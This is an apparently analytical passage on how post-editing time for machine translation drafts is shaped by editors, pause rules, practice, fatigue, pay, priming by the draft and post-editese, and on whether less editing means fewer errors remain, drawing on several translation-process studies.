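The three readings lead to different expectations on four points that researchers can test.

| Disputed point | Editing time measures AI progress | It measures usefulness | Quality needs its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does time depend on the editor? | Yes, but the differences average out | Yes, and so does the system's value | Yes, so time can misjudge a draft |
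| Does the draft bias the editor? | Too little to affect the trend | Perhaps, but it matters only if the client is worse off | Yes, and it makes drafts look better than they are |
| Does less editing mean fewer errors? | Yes, if the finished work stays equally good | Only as far as the job requires | Not reliably, so someone must check for errors |
| Does the trend carry over to other abilities? | Yes, because translation requires broad understanding | Not necessarily, even to other translation jobs | Only if direct tests of those abilities show it |

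## What changes editing time besides the quality of the draft

Translated's averages cover a very large number of jobs, but averaging can't correct for a lasting change in who does the work, what they translate or how they work. Such a change could distort a trend if it affects editing time strongly enough, and researchers have measured several of these effects well.

### Ninety million words of paid work

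The largest independent record comes from the translation agency TranslateMedia. In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) analysed the agency's jobs from January 2019 to June 2021, in which 879 linguists worked on 90 million words in 11 language pairs. They translated about 66 million words without a machine draft and post-edited the other 24 million to the same quality standard.

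On average, post-editing was 66% faster, or about 40% less time per word. But it was 130% faster from English into French and 7% slower from English into Swedish, even though the agency's linguists had post-edited more than a million words in that pair. Speed also varied between jobs, with the middle half of post-editing jobs ranging from 530 to 1,440 words an hour, or 6.8 to 2.5 seconds per word. That gap, within one agency, is nearly three times the fall in editing time that Translated reported between 2015 and 2022.

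These comparisons don't isolate the effect of machine drafts, because the agency's managers chose which jobs to post-edit based on the client's needs and how well the machine handled the subject and language. The texts they picked were often well structured and repetitive, so they may have been easier to translate anyway. Revisers also worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on other translations, for the same pay and under the same standards. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been simpler or better, or that some revisers took less care because they saw post-editing as inferior work. The records aren't enough to separate these explanations.

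A few unusual jobs can also distort an average. From English into Polish, post-editing looked 18% faster than translation, but 11% of the post-editing jobs had extreme speeds, averaging 2,522 words an hour, while the other 89% averaged 520. After Terribile removed the extreme values from both kinds of work, post-editing was 4% slower. At least one extreme value was almost certainly a recording error, because at 9,721 words an hour the editor would barely have had time to read the source and the draft, yet had changed nearly a fifth of the text. Other extreme values may have been genuine.

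The unit also matters, since an average of speeds gives most weight to the fastest jobs and an average of times gives most weight to the slowest. If an editor corrects two equally long texts, one at 500 words an hour and the other at 2,500, the jobs take 7.2 and 1.44 seconds per word, an average of 4.3. Averaging the speeds instead gives 1,500 words an hour, or 2.4 seconds per word. In Terribile's data, post-editing jobs varied 87% more than translation jobs in words per hour, but 34% less in hours per thousand words.

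The amount of editing explains only part of this variation. Terribile measured the correlation between speed and edit distance using Kendall's tau-b, which compares jobs in pairs and ranges from −1 to 1. The correlation was −0.37 for edits to the machine's output, which means that, excluding ties, the more heavily edited job was slower in about 68% of pairs. It weakened to −0.19 when edit distance also covered passages from translation memories, which store earlier translations for reuse.

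### Pauses and the two-minute rule

TranslateMedia's software deleted any period of more than two minutes without activity, so that breaks would not count as work. But translators also stop typing to read the client's instructions, look for a term or think, so the rule removed some of the most demanding parts of the job from the recorded time.

When software deletes long pauses from the editing time, a harder problem can produce a much lower time per word. Suppose an editor spends 40 seconds correcting a 20-word sentence and also has to research a legal term. If the research takes 110 seconds, the total is 150 seconds, or 7.5 seconds per word. If it takes 130 seconds, the software deletes the research time and records only the 40 seconds of correction, or 2 seconds per word.

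The five-minute limit in *QE4PE* would have kept both searches, and *QE4PE* reports that its findings didn't depend on the limit. A company that tracks editing time over many years needs to keep the same rule throughout, but that may not be enough. If better systems leave mainly errors that take long searches to resolve, a two-minute rule will exclude a growing share of the work from the measurement. Translated excludes unusually slow sentences, which could have a similar effect.

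Experimenters can record the screen to check what happened during a pause, as *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) did with four translators at a bank. Recording thousands of freelancers would be expensive and intrusive, so production records will probably always contain some unexplained pauses.

### Fast and slow editors

Several people have to correct the same text to separate the editor's effect on editing time from the draft's. *QE4PE* involved 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Twenty-four of them were timed as they each corrected the same 64 short documents (medical abstracts and social media posts). The others prepared the highlights or judged the results.

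The researchers wanted to know whether highlighting possible errors helps editors, so they compared four conditions:

- no highlights;
- highlights on words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed;
- highlights from a program trained on human error annotations;
- highlights on words for which the translation system's own probabilities were unstable.

They also planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as reversed numbers and added negations, to test how thoroughly people worked.

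With so few editors, purely random assignment could have put the fastest people in one group. To reduce this risk, the researchers timed everyone on a preliminary task and sorted them into fast, average and slow groups. They then randomly assigned one person from each speed group to each condition in each language, which kept them from favouring one condition.

No kind of highlighting made editors consistently faster, and editors who were fast in the preliminary task stayed fast. A statistical model accounted for 93% of the variation in editing times when it included the identities of the editor and the sentence, but only 41% when it didn't. Part of that difference comes from the sentences, which vary in difficulty and in the quality of their drafts. Even so, anyone who judges a draft by one editor's time, without knowing how fast that editor usually works, could be badly wrong.

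With the highlights, Italian editors changed more of the text (12–16%, compared with about 5% without them), while Dutch editors changed less (9–11%, compared with 14%). The effect on speed depended on the material. Compared with their own speed without highlights, two-thirds of editors were slower on medical texts, some taking twice as long, but the same proportion were faster on social media posts. A company that added highlighting to its software could therefore see editing time and the amount of editing rise or fall without any change in the drafts.

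*QE4PE* offers some evidence that fast editors aren't simply less careful than slow ones. Other translators marked the errors in a sample of the drafts and edited versions, and the researchers found no clear link between an editor's speed and the improvement in quality. With 12 editors per language, though, they could easily have missed a modest link. Highlights did make editors somewhat more thorough. Editors who had them corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors, although most said the highlights had not influenced their choices.

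In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, translators' speed was closely associated with their willingness to leave the draft unchanged. They averaged 359 words an hour when translating from scratch and 979 when post-editing, but individual gains varied greatly.

| Editor | Drafts left unchanged | Gain in speed from post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| P06 | 25% | 404% |
| P09 | 25% | 234% |
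| P02 | 20% | 411% |
| P05 | 18% | 275% |
| P10 | 16% | 169% |
| P03 | 3% | 73% |
| P04 | 3% | 92% |
| P08 | 2% | 105% |
| P07 | 0% | −7% |

Each editor post-edited half of the 200 sentences, all translated by the same system, so differences between the drafts are unlikely to explain a range this wide. The editors must have differed in what they thought needed changing or in how much the drafts influenced them. A tenth editor left 68% of the drafts unchanged, and the researchers removed that person's data. Five raters found no clear difference in quality between post-edited sentences and sentences translated from scratch, but they compared only 47 pairs.

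A production record may contain many editors like the tenth. Translated leaves unchanged sentences out of its average, so drafts that such an editor accepts outright don't affect it. But the average would still include a sentence in which the editor fixed a comma and missed a mistranslation.

### Allowing for the editor and the sentence

Some translators are faster than others, so studies usually use a repeated-measures design, in which each person works under every condition. In the Hindi study, everyone translated some sentences from scratch and post-edited others. A fast translator is then fast in both conditions, and comparing the two shows how much the draft helped.

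Researchers normally analyse the results with a mixed-effects model. A simple version looks like this:

log(time) = baseline + condition + text length + editor + sentence + remaining variation

The editor term raises or lowers all of one person's expected times. The sentence term raises or lowers everyone's expected time on a particular sentence. The condition term then estimates the effect of a change such as a better translation system, after accounting for who edited which sentences. More elaborate versions also let that effect differ between people, which makes sense when one person gains nothing from a draft and another becomes five times as fast.

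*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) used this method to compare languages. Eighteen professional translators, three for each of six target languages, worked on the same 112 English documents. For each document, one of a language's three translators worked from scratch, another corrected a Google Translate draft, and the third corrected a draft from the open-source system mBART-50. The translators rotated between these roles. The table converts their median speeds to seconds per source word.

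| Target language | From scratch | Google draft | mBART-50 draft | Median gain in speed with Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 84% |
| Dutch | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 119% |
| Italian | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 96% |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 34% |
| Ukrainian | 7.5 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 71% |
| Vietnamese | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 32% |

Google's drafts scored better on automatic measures of quality, and translators corrected them faster in all six languages. This is good evidence that editing time can reflect a real difference between systems when the texts and working conditions are the same.

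Comparisons across languages are much less reliable. Translators took 2.4 seconds per word to correct Google's Turkish drafts and 3.2 to correct its Italian ones. This doesn't necessarily mean the Turkish drafts were better, because the Turkish translators were already fast without a draft. Drafts increased their speed by only 34%, while the Italian translators nearly doubled theirs. With three translators per language, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the languages and how much from the translators.

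The mixed-effects model gives a fairer comparison because it estimates how much each draft reduced the time. For Ukrainian, a Google draft lowered the logarithm of the time by 0.49, which multiplies the time by e^−0.49, or about 0.61, a saving of about 39%. For Italian, it lowered the logarithm by 0.89, a saving of about 59%.

A change in the mix of languages could also produce a false trend. By the table's figures, if a company's work went from half Dutch and half Italian to four-fifths Dutch, its average editing time for Google drafts would fall from about 2.7 to 2.3 seconds per word. The average would improve by 13% even though the drafts were no better in either language. To rule this out, a company can publish a separate trend for each language or calculate the average with the same mix of languages every year.

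### Which errors take time

Koponen and colleagues found that some kinds of error take longer to correct than others. *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* (Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues, 2017) tested this with finer error categories and more measures of effort. Thirteen professionals and ten students corrected Google's Dutch translations of English news passages while software logged their keystrokes and an eye tracker followed their gaze. The researchers had graded each error for severity beforehand, and they tested which kinds of error best predicted each measure of effort.

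| Sign of effort | Errors that predicted it |
|---|---|
| Editing time | Poor coherence, such as a statement that makes no logical sense |
| Number of eye fixations | Poor coherence; shifts in meaning |
| Average length of a fixation | Shifts in meaning, but only for students |
| HTER | Grammatical agreement; shifts in meaning; spelling, mainly for students |

In one shift in meaning, the draft translated "donned shades" (put on sunglasses) with Dutch words meaning "created shadows". If a new system eliminated agreement errors, such as a wrong article before a noun, but not incoherent passages, HTER would fall while editing time might barely change.

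Experience made little difference to overall pace. Professionals averaged 4.6 seconds per word and students 4.7, while times for individual sentences varied by about 4 seconds around those averages. Professionals seemed to slow down more than students when a draft was incoherent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, experienced editors may notice more of these problems or take more trouble over them.

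Vieira's study of French–English post-editing, by contrast, found that mental effort was associated with thinking about grammar and word choice, but not about the text's coherence. The software may partly explain the difference. Vieira measured effort while participants saw one sentence at a time, which makes problems that run across sentences hard to notice, whereas the Dutch editors could see the whole text. If a company switched its display from single sentences to full documents, its editors might therefore spend more time on the same drafts because they could see more of the problems.

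Pause length can mislead in a similar way. In the Hindi study described earlier, pauses were fewer but about 12% longer, though the increase in length may have been due to chance. Total pause time still fell by more than half, so anyone judging by pause length alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how demanding the work was.

### Practice and the order of tasks

People get faster at post-editing as they become used to the software and to the machine's typical mistakes. *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017) compares the size of this effect with that of a better system. Over five days, 29 translation students corrected patent summaries translated from English into German. Some drafts came from a fixed system, and others from a version that learned from each correction. Different students edited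 the two versions of each document, so nobody saw the same text twice.

The researchers' mixed-effects model included both the system and the day, with the following results.

| Change | Effect on editing time |
|---|---|
| Adaptive system instead of the fixed one | −4%, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Second day instead of the first | −17% |
| Third day | −21% |
| Fourth day | −27% |
| Fifth day | −29% |

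Four days of experience reduced editing time about eight times as much as the adaptive system did. Editing time did not show the adaptive system's improvement, but the other measures all did. HTER fell from about 35% to 30%, keystrokes and mouse clicks fell by 17%, and students' ratings of the drafts rose from 44 to 50 out of 100.

Students have more to learn than professionals, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect of practice in paid work. But experienced translators can still be new to post-editing. When Daems and colleagues tested their professionals in spring 2015, some had basic experience of post-editing, but none had post-edited an entire text. Translated's trend begins in the same year. Its translators may have had more practice, but if they were still getting used to post-editing, some of the later fall in editing time would be due to their learning.

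Experimenters can reduce practice effects with a warm-up. Sarti and colleagues had everyone edit five warm-up documents first and left those times out of the analysis. The order of the remaining documents did not significantly help to explain editing times, so they dropped it from their model. Professionals may therefore improve little over the rest of an experiment after a warm-up.

Another precaution is to counterbalance the order of tasks. Daems and colleagues used a Latin square, in which each task appears equally often in each position. With three tasks, one editor might work in the order A, B, C, another in the order B, C, A and a third in the order C, A, B. Editors still get faster or more tired during the session, but this affects all the tasks about equally.

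Historical data can't be counterbalanced, because every translator on Translated's platform used the systems of 2015 before those of 2022. Their drafts improved as they gained years of practice. A company could separate the two effects by having its current editors correct drafts from old and new systems in random order. The old drafts would take less time than they did originally if the editors had become more skilled, and about the same time if all the improvement had come from the systems.

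### Fatigue

Fatigue is harder to allow for because it can raise or lower editing time. A fresh editor might spend 20 seconds reading a 20-word sentence and 10 seconds correcting each of its two faults, a total of 40 seconds, or 2 seconds per word. A tired editor who did everything 20% more slowly would take 2.4 seconds per word. But if the tired editor also decided that one fault didn't matter and left it in, the sentence would take 36 seconds, or 1.8 seconds per word. Judged by editing time, the draft would then seem better than it did with the fresh editor, although the draft is the same and the finished translation is worse.

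Mao (2022), in *Differentiated Measurements for Fatigue and Demotivation in Translation Process*, reviews psychological theories in which tired people either put in extra effort to keep up their performance or lower their goals. Those who put in extra effort may show no visible decline for a long time, while those who lower their goals may keep working quickly. Boredom and low motivation can produce much the same behaviour, so a change in speed doesn't reveal its cause.

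There is little direct evidence of how fatigue affects post-editing. Mao points out that translation researchers routinely try to keep fatigue from affecting their experiments but seldom measure it, so they don't know how well they have succeeded. The closest comparison in the review is a study of computer work in which signs of fatigue appeared after 30 to 40 minutes. Karimova and colleagues' sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, long enough for similar fatigue to appear, but their model only distinguished between days, not between earlier and later parts of a session. Fatigue could have slowed the students within each session while practice made them faster from one day to the next.

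A proper test of fatigue would have the same editors correct equally difficult texts early and late in a long session, with the texts in counterbalanced order. It would also have to count the remaining errors, to distinguish editors who had become faster through practice from those who had started to leave errors uncorrected. Mao recommends combining people's own reports of tiredness with physical signs such as blinking, since neither is reliable alone.

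Fatigue affects a trend over several years only if the level of fatigue changes. A translator who is tired every afternoon affects each year's average in the same way. But if a company's editors began to work longer days, or to spend more of the day post-editing, fatigue could have a larger effect on the company's figures, and it would be hard to predict whether it would raise or lower them.

### Pay, deadlines and instructions

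Most freelancers decide for themselves how long to spend on a sentence, and how a company pays them can affect that decision. At 3 cents a word, an editor who takes 2 seconds per word earns $54 an hour. If the company cuts the rate to 2 cents, the editor earns $36 an hour at the same pace and would have to work at about 1.3 seconds per word to earn as much as before. Some editors would speed up, and the average editing time would fall even though the drafts were no better. Others might leave, which would change the mix of editors.

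Some agencies base translators' pay on edit distance. In a summary of the TranslateMedia research for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, a professional body, Terribile urges them to stop. The method is unfair to translators because edits are a poor guide to time, and it may encourage unnecessary changes. A measure of correction effort is less trustworthy when translators can earn more by raising it.

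The main experiments avoided these problems by keeping pay constant. In the Hindi study, translators received the going rate whether or not they had a machine draft. Sarti and colleagues paid for every word as if it were new and gave translators ample time. This makes comparisons within each study fairer, but neither study can show how much pay affects editing time. To find out, a company would have to offer randomly chosen editors different terms for the same drafts and check the quality of what they delivered.

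Evidence on deadlines is mostly indirect. A hurried editor would probably overlook more errors, as the hurried annotators did in the study by Popov and colleagues, and wouldn't spend time correcting errors they hadn't seen. Instructions about speed can have a similar effect. Vieira told participants to work as fast as possible and also to produce a text fit for publication. Daems and colleagues asked for the same quality but set no time limit. Editors may balance speed and quality differently, so times from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

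High standards can cancel out the time a draft saves. In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation*, three of the four bank translators worked faster with machine drafts. The fourth, whose translations were of above-average quality, slowed from 511 words an hour to 469. Screen recordings showed that the two translators working into Italian, including the one who slowed down, made more stylistic changes than their colleagues working into French. The researchers suggest that machine drafts may help less when the aim is the highest possible quality. Only one translator showed this pattern, but it fits the difference between a light and a full edit.

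How people understand the task may also affect how much they edit. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked translations that other people had post-edited, along with some machine translations that nobody had corrected. The researchers expected people to look for less to fix when reviewing than when post-editing, and the reviewers did change the uncorrected translations less than some of the texts that had already been corrected. But human translations changed by similar amounts in both stages, scoring 0.90 for similarity to the original after post-editing and 0.87 after review, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the label on a job matters. A firmer test would give the same drafts to randomly chosen editors under different labels, with the same pay and deadline for everyone.

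## How a machine draft primes and anchors its editor

Even when pay, deadlines and instructions stay the same, a draft can change what its editor regards as a good translation. The editor starts with a complete sentence instead of having to find every word, and the draft's wording may lead them to a translation they would never have written alone. The number of changes and the time they take would then depend on how much the draft's wording influences the editor, as well as on how good the draft is.

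### Why an editor leaves a phrase alone

Suppose a machine translates a French sentence as "She succeeded in opening the door". An editor translating the sentence without the draft would have written "She managed to open the door", but with the draft might leave it unchanged for several reasons.

An editor may leave a phrase in a machine draft unchanged because of priming, in which exposure to words or structures makes them come to mind more readily. A primed editor reads "succeeded in opening" and never thinks of "managed to open". The cause may instead be anchoring, in which a person's judgement stays too close to the first answer they saw. An anchored editor thinks of "managed to open" and knows the client wants natural English, but still decides the draft is near enough. Or the editor may compare the two versions and rightly conclude that either will do. The software records no edits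 in any of these cases.

*Current evidence of post-editese* (Farrell, 2023) points out that the international standard for post-editing recommends using as much of the machine's output as possible. Editors are therefore expected to accept a good draft, and a low number of edits is not by itself evidence of bias.

One way to test whether a draft influences its editors is to randomly assign them different drafts of the same source text. Because the assignment is random, the drafts must have shaped the results if most editors who receive "succeeded in" keep it and most who receive "managed to" keep that.

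The other design compares editing with translation from scratch, because some translators would write "succeeded in opening" without seeing the draft. If 30% of translators choose it unaided and 80% of editors keep it, the draft accounts for about 50 of those 80 percentage points.

Neither design shows that the influence did any harm, so someone also has to judge the quality of the finished texts. Telling priming from anchoring is harder, because it requires evidence of how editors reached their decisions, such as eye movements or alternatives they typed and then deleted. Translation researchers often call any pull towards the draft "priming", whatever the mechanism.

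### Faster, better and closer to the draft

Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, compared editing machine drafts with translating from scratch. They hired 48 freelance translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German, to translate 27 English sentences from Wikipedia. Each translator did some sentences unaided and the rest with a Google Translate draft already in the text box, which they could edit or delete. The researchers assigned sentences to the two conditions at random, and nobody translated the same sentence twice.

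On average, translators were faster with a draft in all three languages, though six of the 16 German translators were faster without one. Crowd workers who compared the finished translations in pairs ranked the post-edited versions higher in all three languages, though the evidence was weakest for German.

Green and colleagues tested for priming by measuring the edit distance between Google's suggestion and every finished translation, including those by people who had never seen the suggestion. These unaided translations served as a baseline because they could resemble the suggestion only by chance or because they shared its source sentence. In all three languages, post-edited translations were closer to the suggestion than unaided ones were.

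The translators still rewrote a good deal. Google had translated "loss of train of thought" into French as "perte d'un train de la pensée", which suggests a railway train. One editor changed this to the French idiom "perte du fil de la pensée" (loss of the thread of thought), but kept the structure of the surrounding sentence. Other translators pasted the draft elsewhere and took only parts of it. Their final versions differed from both the draft and the unaided translations.

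The drafts also changed how people worked. Unaided translators mostly read the sentence, typed a translation and then revised it. With a draft, these phases ran together, and pauses took up more of the total time.

The translators therefore stayed closer to the draft and produced better translations. The draft's influence seems to have helped more often than it hurt in this experiment, although the raters were not professionals and judged each sentence separately. The drafts also dated from 2012, when errors such as the railway train gave editors plenty of reason to change the machine's wording.

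### Choosing a sentence structure

Priming can affect grammar as well as words. In *The role of syntactic variation in translation and post-editing*, Bangalore, Behrens and colleagues (2015) studied translations of the same English texts into Danish, German, Spanish and Hindi. They labelled each clause by its type, whether it was active or passive, and how many participants its verb involved. They could then see where people had chosen the same structure and where they had not.

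People translating from scratch spent longer reading and writing the passages whose translations varied most in structure, which makes sense if choosing between structures takes effort. In post-editing, the researchers found no link between this variation and the time spent reading the source. They concluded that the machine draft had primed the editors, presumably by supplying a structure before they had to choose one.

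The evidence is indirect, because failing to find a link doesn't prove that none exists. Editors also usually look at the source less than translators do, which could weaken the link even if the draft had no effect on their choice of structure.

Priming also occurs when people translate from scratch. *Syntactic Variance and Priming Effects in Translation* (2016), a companion study by the same team, found that translators responded faster when the source and the translation shared a structure. The source text apparently primes everyone who reads it, so comparing editors with unaided translators isolates the additional influence of the draft.

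### Source first or draft first

If a draft influences editors because they read it before forming their own version, showing them the source first might weaken the effect. Volkart, Girletti and colleagues tested this in *Source or Target First?* (2022) with 20 translation students at the University of Geneva. The students corrected DeepL's French or Italian translation of an English news article of about 540 words. For half of the article, the software showed only the source of each segment until the student clicked to see the draft. For the other half, it showed the draft first. The students were in two groups, and each group saw the source first for a different half.

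A translation professor for each language had already marked the errors in the drafts, 52 in French and 42 in Italian. The researchers counted how many of these the students corrected. They also counted optional changes, meaning edits to wording the professor had not marked as wrong.

| Result | Source first | Draft first |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per word | 6.60 | 6.42 |
| Marked errors corrected | 50.5% | 50.0% |
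| Optional changes per 100 words | 5.1 | 4.3 |

Students who saw the source first made slightly more optional changes to acceptable wording, which fits weaker priming. This was the only statistically significant difference. They were not detectably better at correcting errors, but the experiment had too few students to rule out an advantage of up to about seven percentage points in the share of errors corrected.

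The software also recorded how long students waited before revealing the hidden text. When they saw the source segment first, they opened the draft after an average of 4.2 seconds, about as long as it takes to read the segment. When they saw the draft first, they spent 57.8 seconds on it before opening the source. Screen recordings showed that many had started editing or looking things up by then, and some had finished the segment before checking the source.

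An editor who doesn't consult the source can repair awkward French but cannot tell when a fluent sentence says the wrong thing. The layout of an editing program can steer edits, as the error highlights in *QE4PE* also did. The students who edited this way had little practice in post-editing, and professionals may consult the source more readily.

### Anchoring without a machine

Litwin (2025), in *Translation and Anchoring Bias*, looked for anchoring in 94 Polish translations of the same English sentence, each by a different student. The sentence came from a tourist text about Rhodes that had been translated from Greek. It contained the phrase "one can determine the ruins" of a church, where "see" would have been more natural than "determine". The students had no machine draft, so the possible anchor was this English wording.

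Sixty-six of the 94 students kept the underlying idea of a person perceiving the ruins. The other 28 made the ruins the subject, as in "the ruins stand opposite the palace". Litwin also examined the sentence's order of information, which was sensible in English. Again, 66 students kept it and 28 changed it. Students therefore kept the awkward pattern as often as the sensible one.

The students who kept one pattern were no more likely to keep the other. Only 45 students kept both, about as many as chance would produce. If some people were generally more prone to anchoring, one would expect more of them to have kept both.

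Litwin's figures cannot show how strong the anchoring was. Keeping 70% of a pattern suggests a strong pull if writers would otherwise split evenly between structures, but many Polish writers might have chosen the same structure anyway. Some students may also have consulted one another, although Litwin treats the translations as individual work because the students finished them at home. A proper test would randomly assign students to English versions with different wording. Litwin also tested whether keeping the original patterns changed the average number of characters per word and found no statistically significant differences.

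### Post-editese

If drafts influence editors consistently, they should leave traces in the corrected texts. Researchers call these traces "post-editese", after "translationese", the term for features that distinguish translations from texts originally written in the same language.

Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for such traces in three collections of news articles and subtitles, covering five language directions. Each collection included raw machine translations, post-edited versions and translations from scratch. The study used four measures:

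- Lexical variety = different words ÷ all words. A ten-word sentence that uses "the" twice and every other word once scores 0.9.
- Lexical density = content words ÷ all words. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
- Length difference = difference in characters between source and translation ÷ length of the source. A low score means that the translation is about as long as the original.
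- Grammatical distance from the source language = misfit with typical source-language patterns − misfit with typical target-language patterns. The patterns are sequences of word classes, such as article, adjective, noun. A low score means that the translation follows the source language's habits more closely.

The table shows how far post-edited and raw machine translations differed from human translations, across six comparisons.

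| Measure | Post-edited | Raw machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical variety | 1.2–4.8% lower | 2.9–10.9% lower |
| Lexical density | 0.5–4.3% lower | 0.7–5.1% lower |
| Length difference | From 38.5% lower to 6.7% higher | 9.1–38.5% lower |
| Grammatical distance from the source language | 2.0–13.8% lower | 3.1–33.7% lower |

The post-edited texts always fell between the machine output and the human translations in lexical variety. Grammatical distance followed the same order in five of the six comparisons. These results are consistent with editors removing some recurring patterns in the machine output and keeping others.

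Some of the larger differences may have other causes. In one news collection, the human translators worked from Czech originals, while the machines and editors worked from English, German or Spanish versions. In the subtitle collection, the post-editors were professionals, but those who translated from scratch could be volunteers. Toral suggests this may explain the one exception on length, because inexperienced translators tend to stay close to the source.

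The Chinese–English news collection, drawn from the data behind Microsoft's claim of human parity, avoids both problems. Its post-edited texts had 4.8% less lexical variety and 0.5% less density than its human translations, with a 9.9% smaller length difference and a 3.3% smaller grammatical distance. The traces therefore aren't limited to the weaker comparisons, but most of them are small.

The subtitle collection also shows that an edit rate can miss such traces. Drafts from neural systems needed fewer edits, as measured by HTER, than drafts from older statistical systems, but they had less lexical variety, and so did the texts that editors produced from them. From English into German, for instance, texts edited from neural drafts had 4.2% less variety than human translations, while those edited from statistical drafts had 3.5% less.

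A narrower vocabulary is not always worse. A manual that calls a part a "valve" every time is better than one that alternates between three names, and Toral acknowledges this tension between variety and consistency. Post-editese is evidence that the draft influenced the result, but whether it lowers quality depends on the text.

### Weak and conflicting traces

Other studies have had trouble finding post-editese. In *Translationese and Post-editese* (2017), neither translation students nor a computer program using 55 linguistic features could reliably tell post-edited Dutch news from human translations. *Post-editese in Literary Translations* (2021) examined two English novels translated into Brazilian Portuguese and found evidence of post-editese in only one.

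The traces seem to depend on the circumstances. Castilho, Resende and Mitkov (2019), in *What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?*, found them especially in lightly edited texts and in certain subject areas. Volkart and Bouillon (2022), in *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context*, found a poorer vocabulary in professionals' post-edited work. But in *Are post-editese features really universal?* (2023), they compared two language pairs and three translation systems and found that both the languages and the system could greatly affect the traces.

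Farrell's experiment shows the machine draft's influence on the choice of a single phrase. Two groups of Italian translation students worked on two short Wikipedia extracts, each group translating one and post-editing the other. One extract contained "there are" four times. DeepL had translated it three times as "ci sono" and once as "vi sono", a more formal equivalent.

| Italian for "there are" | Translated from scratch | Post-edited |
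|---|---|---|
| "ci sono" | 50% | 65% |
| "vi sono" | 7% | 24% |
| Anything else | 43% | 11% |

All these renderings could be correct, so the editors had no errors to fix. But few editors used phrases such as "si possono trovare" ("one can find"), which unaided students had chosen fairly often. By contrast, editors split or joined sentences about as often as translators did, so the draft had no clear effect on that choice.

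The traces in Farrell's experiment were weaker than in a small 2018 test, where counting "ci sono" correctly classified all six professionals' texts as post-edited or human translations. The same method classified about three-quarters of the new texts correctly. DeepL's output had become more varied, and the edited texts may have become more varied with it.

A more recent randomized experiment, *BlAInded by Fluency* (2026), fits that explanation. Students' editing removed the differences in sentence structure between two drafts but not the differences in vocabulary.

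### A yardstick that the draft helped to make

HTER compares a draft with its corrected version, and part of the agreement between them may come from the draft's influence on the editor.

Suppose the French source is "Faute de moyens, la ville a renoncé à rouvrir la piscine cet été", and three people or systems produce the following:

- Machine draft: "For lack of means, the town has renounced to reopen the pool this summer."
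- Corrected version: "For lack of means, the town has declined to reopen the pool this summer."
- Independent translation: "The town cannot afford to reopen the pool this summer."

The editor replaced one word, and the corrected version has 14 words, so HTER is 1 ÷ 14, or about 7%. Turning the same draft into the independent translation takes four deletions and two substitutions. That translation has 10 words, so the edit rate is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%.

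Neither figure is right for every purpose. "Renounced to reopen" is an error, and both comparisons count it. "For lack of means" is correct but stiff, and few people would write it without the French or the draft in front of them. If the client wanted natural English, the editor should have changed it, and HTER is too low. If the client only wanted to inform residents, the phrase was acceptable, and the independent comparison wrongly counts four deletions against it. The corrected version would also score 60% against the independent translation, even though the editor had fixed its only error.

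Comparisons with an independent translation count harmless differences as faults because most sentences have many good translations. Carl and Schaeffer (2017), in *Why Translation Is Difficult*, examined how 22 people translated "He was given four life sentences" into Spanish. All 22 used "cuatro" for "four". For "given", they used 13 different words or phrases, and one person's translation had no direct equivalent. Carl and Schaeffer express this variety as entropy, where *p* is the share of translators who chose each option:

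Entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

"Four" has an entropy of 0, since there was only one choice, while "given" has an entropy of 3.55, equivalent to choosing between about 12 equally likely options (2^3.55). If one of these translators' versions were the reference, another's would match it on "given" only about 6% of the time. A measure using that reference would count nearly all the other choices as errors.

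Automatic scores usually compare a draft with an independent translation, so they can be a poor guide to correction effort. Sarti and colleagues found little relation between scores and effort across their six languages. Google's drafts sped translators up the most in Dutch and the least in Vietnamese, yet the Dutch drafts scored poorly and the Vietnamese drafts scored well.

Using HTER to compare systems has a further problem, because each system's draft leads to a different corrected text. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), human evaluators gave DeepL's drafts the highest scores, but the texts edited from them averaged 84.5 points, compared with 89.7 for those edited from Systran's drafts. The corrected texts that HTER would use as references were therefore not equally good for both systems.

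The draft's influence can also shorten editing time, since an editor who never thinks of a better phrase spends no time typing it. If it shortens the work by about the same proportion every year, it has little effect on the percentage decline in editing time. But if newer drafts are more persuasive than older ones, editing time will fall faster than the drafts improve. The comparison of old and new drafts proposed earlier could detect this if some translators also worked without a draft and independent judges assessed the finished texts without knowing how each was made.

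## Whether less editing means fewer errors remain

An editor who trusts a persuasive draft may overlook its mistakes and so spend no time correcting them. A fall in editing time can therefore mean that drafts contain fewer errors or that editors are missing more of them. To find out which, someone has to count the errors left in the finished text.

### Errors found and errors left

A simple model separates the two explanations. Let *E* be the number of errors in the draft and *d* the share that the editor finds and corrects:

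Errors left = (1 − *d*) × *E* + errors the editor introduces

Editing time = reading time + *d* × *E* × time per correction

Suppose a 100-word draft has 10 errors, and an editor needs 100 seconds to read it against the source and 15 seconds for each correction. An editor who finds 80% of the errors makes eight corrections, takes 2.2 seconds per word and leaves two errors. An editor who finds only 60% of the errors in the same draft takes 1.9 seconds per word and leaves four. The table adds two better drafts, assuming in every case that the editor introduces no errors.

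| Errors in the draft | Share found | Seconds per word | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 60% | 1.9 | 4 |
| 7.5 on average | 80% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.45 | 2 |

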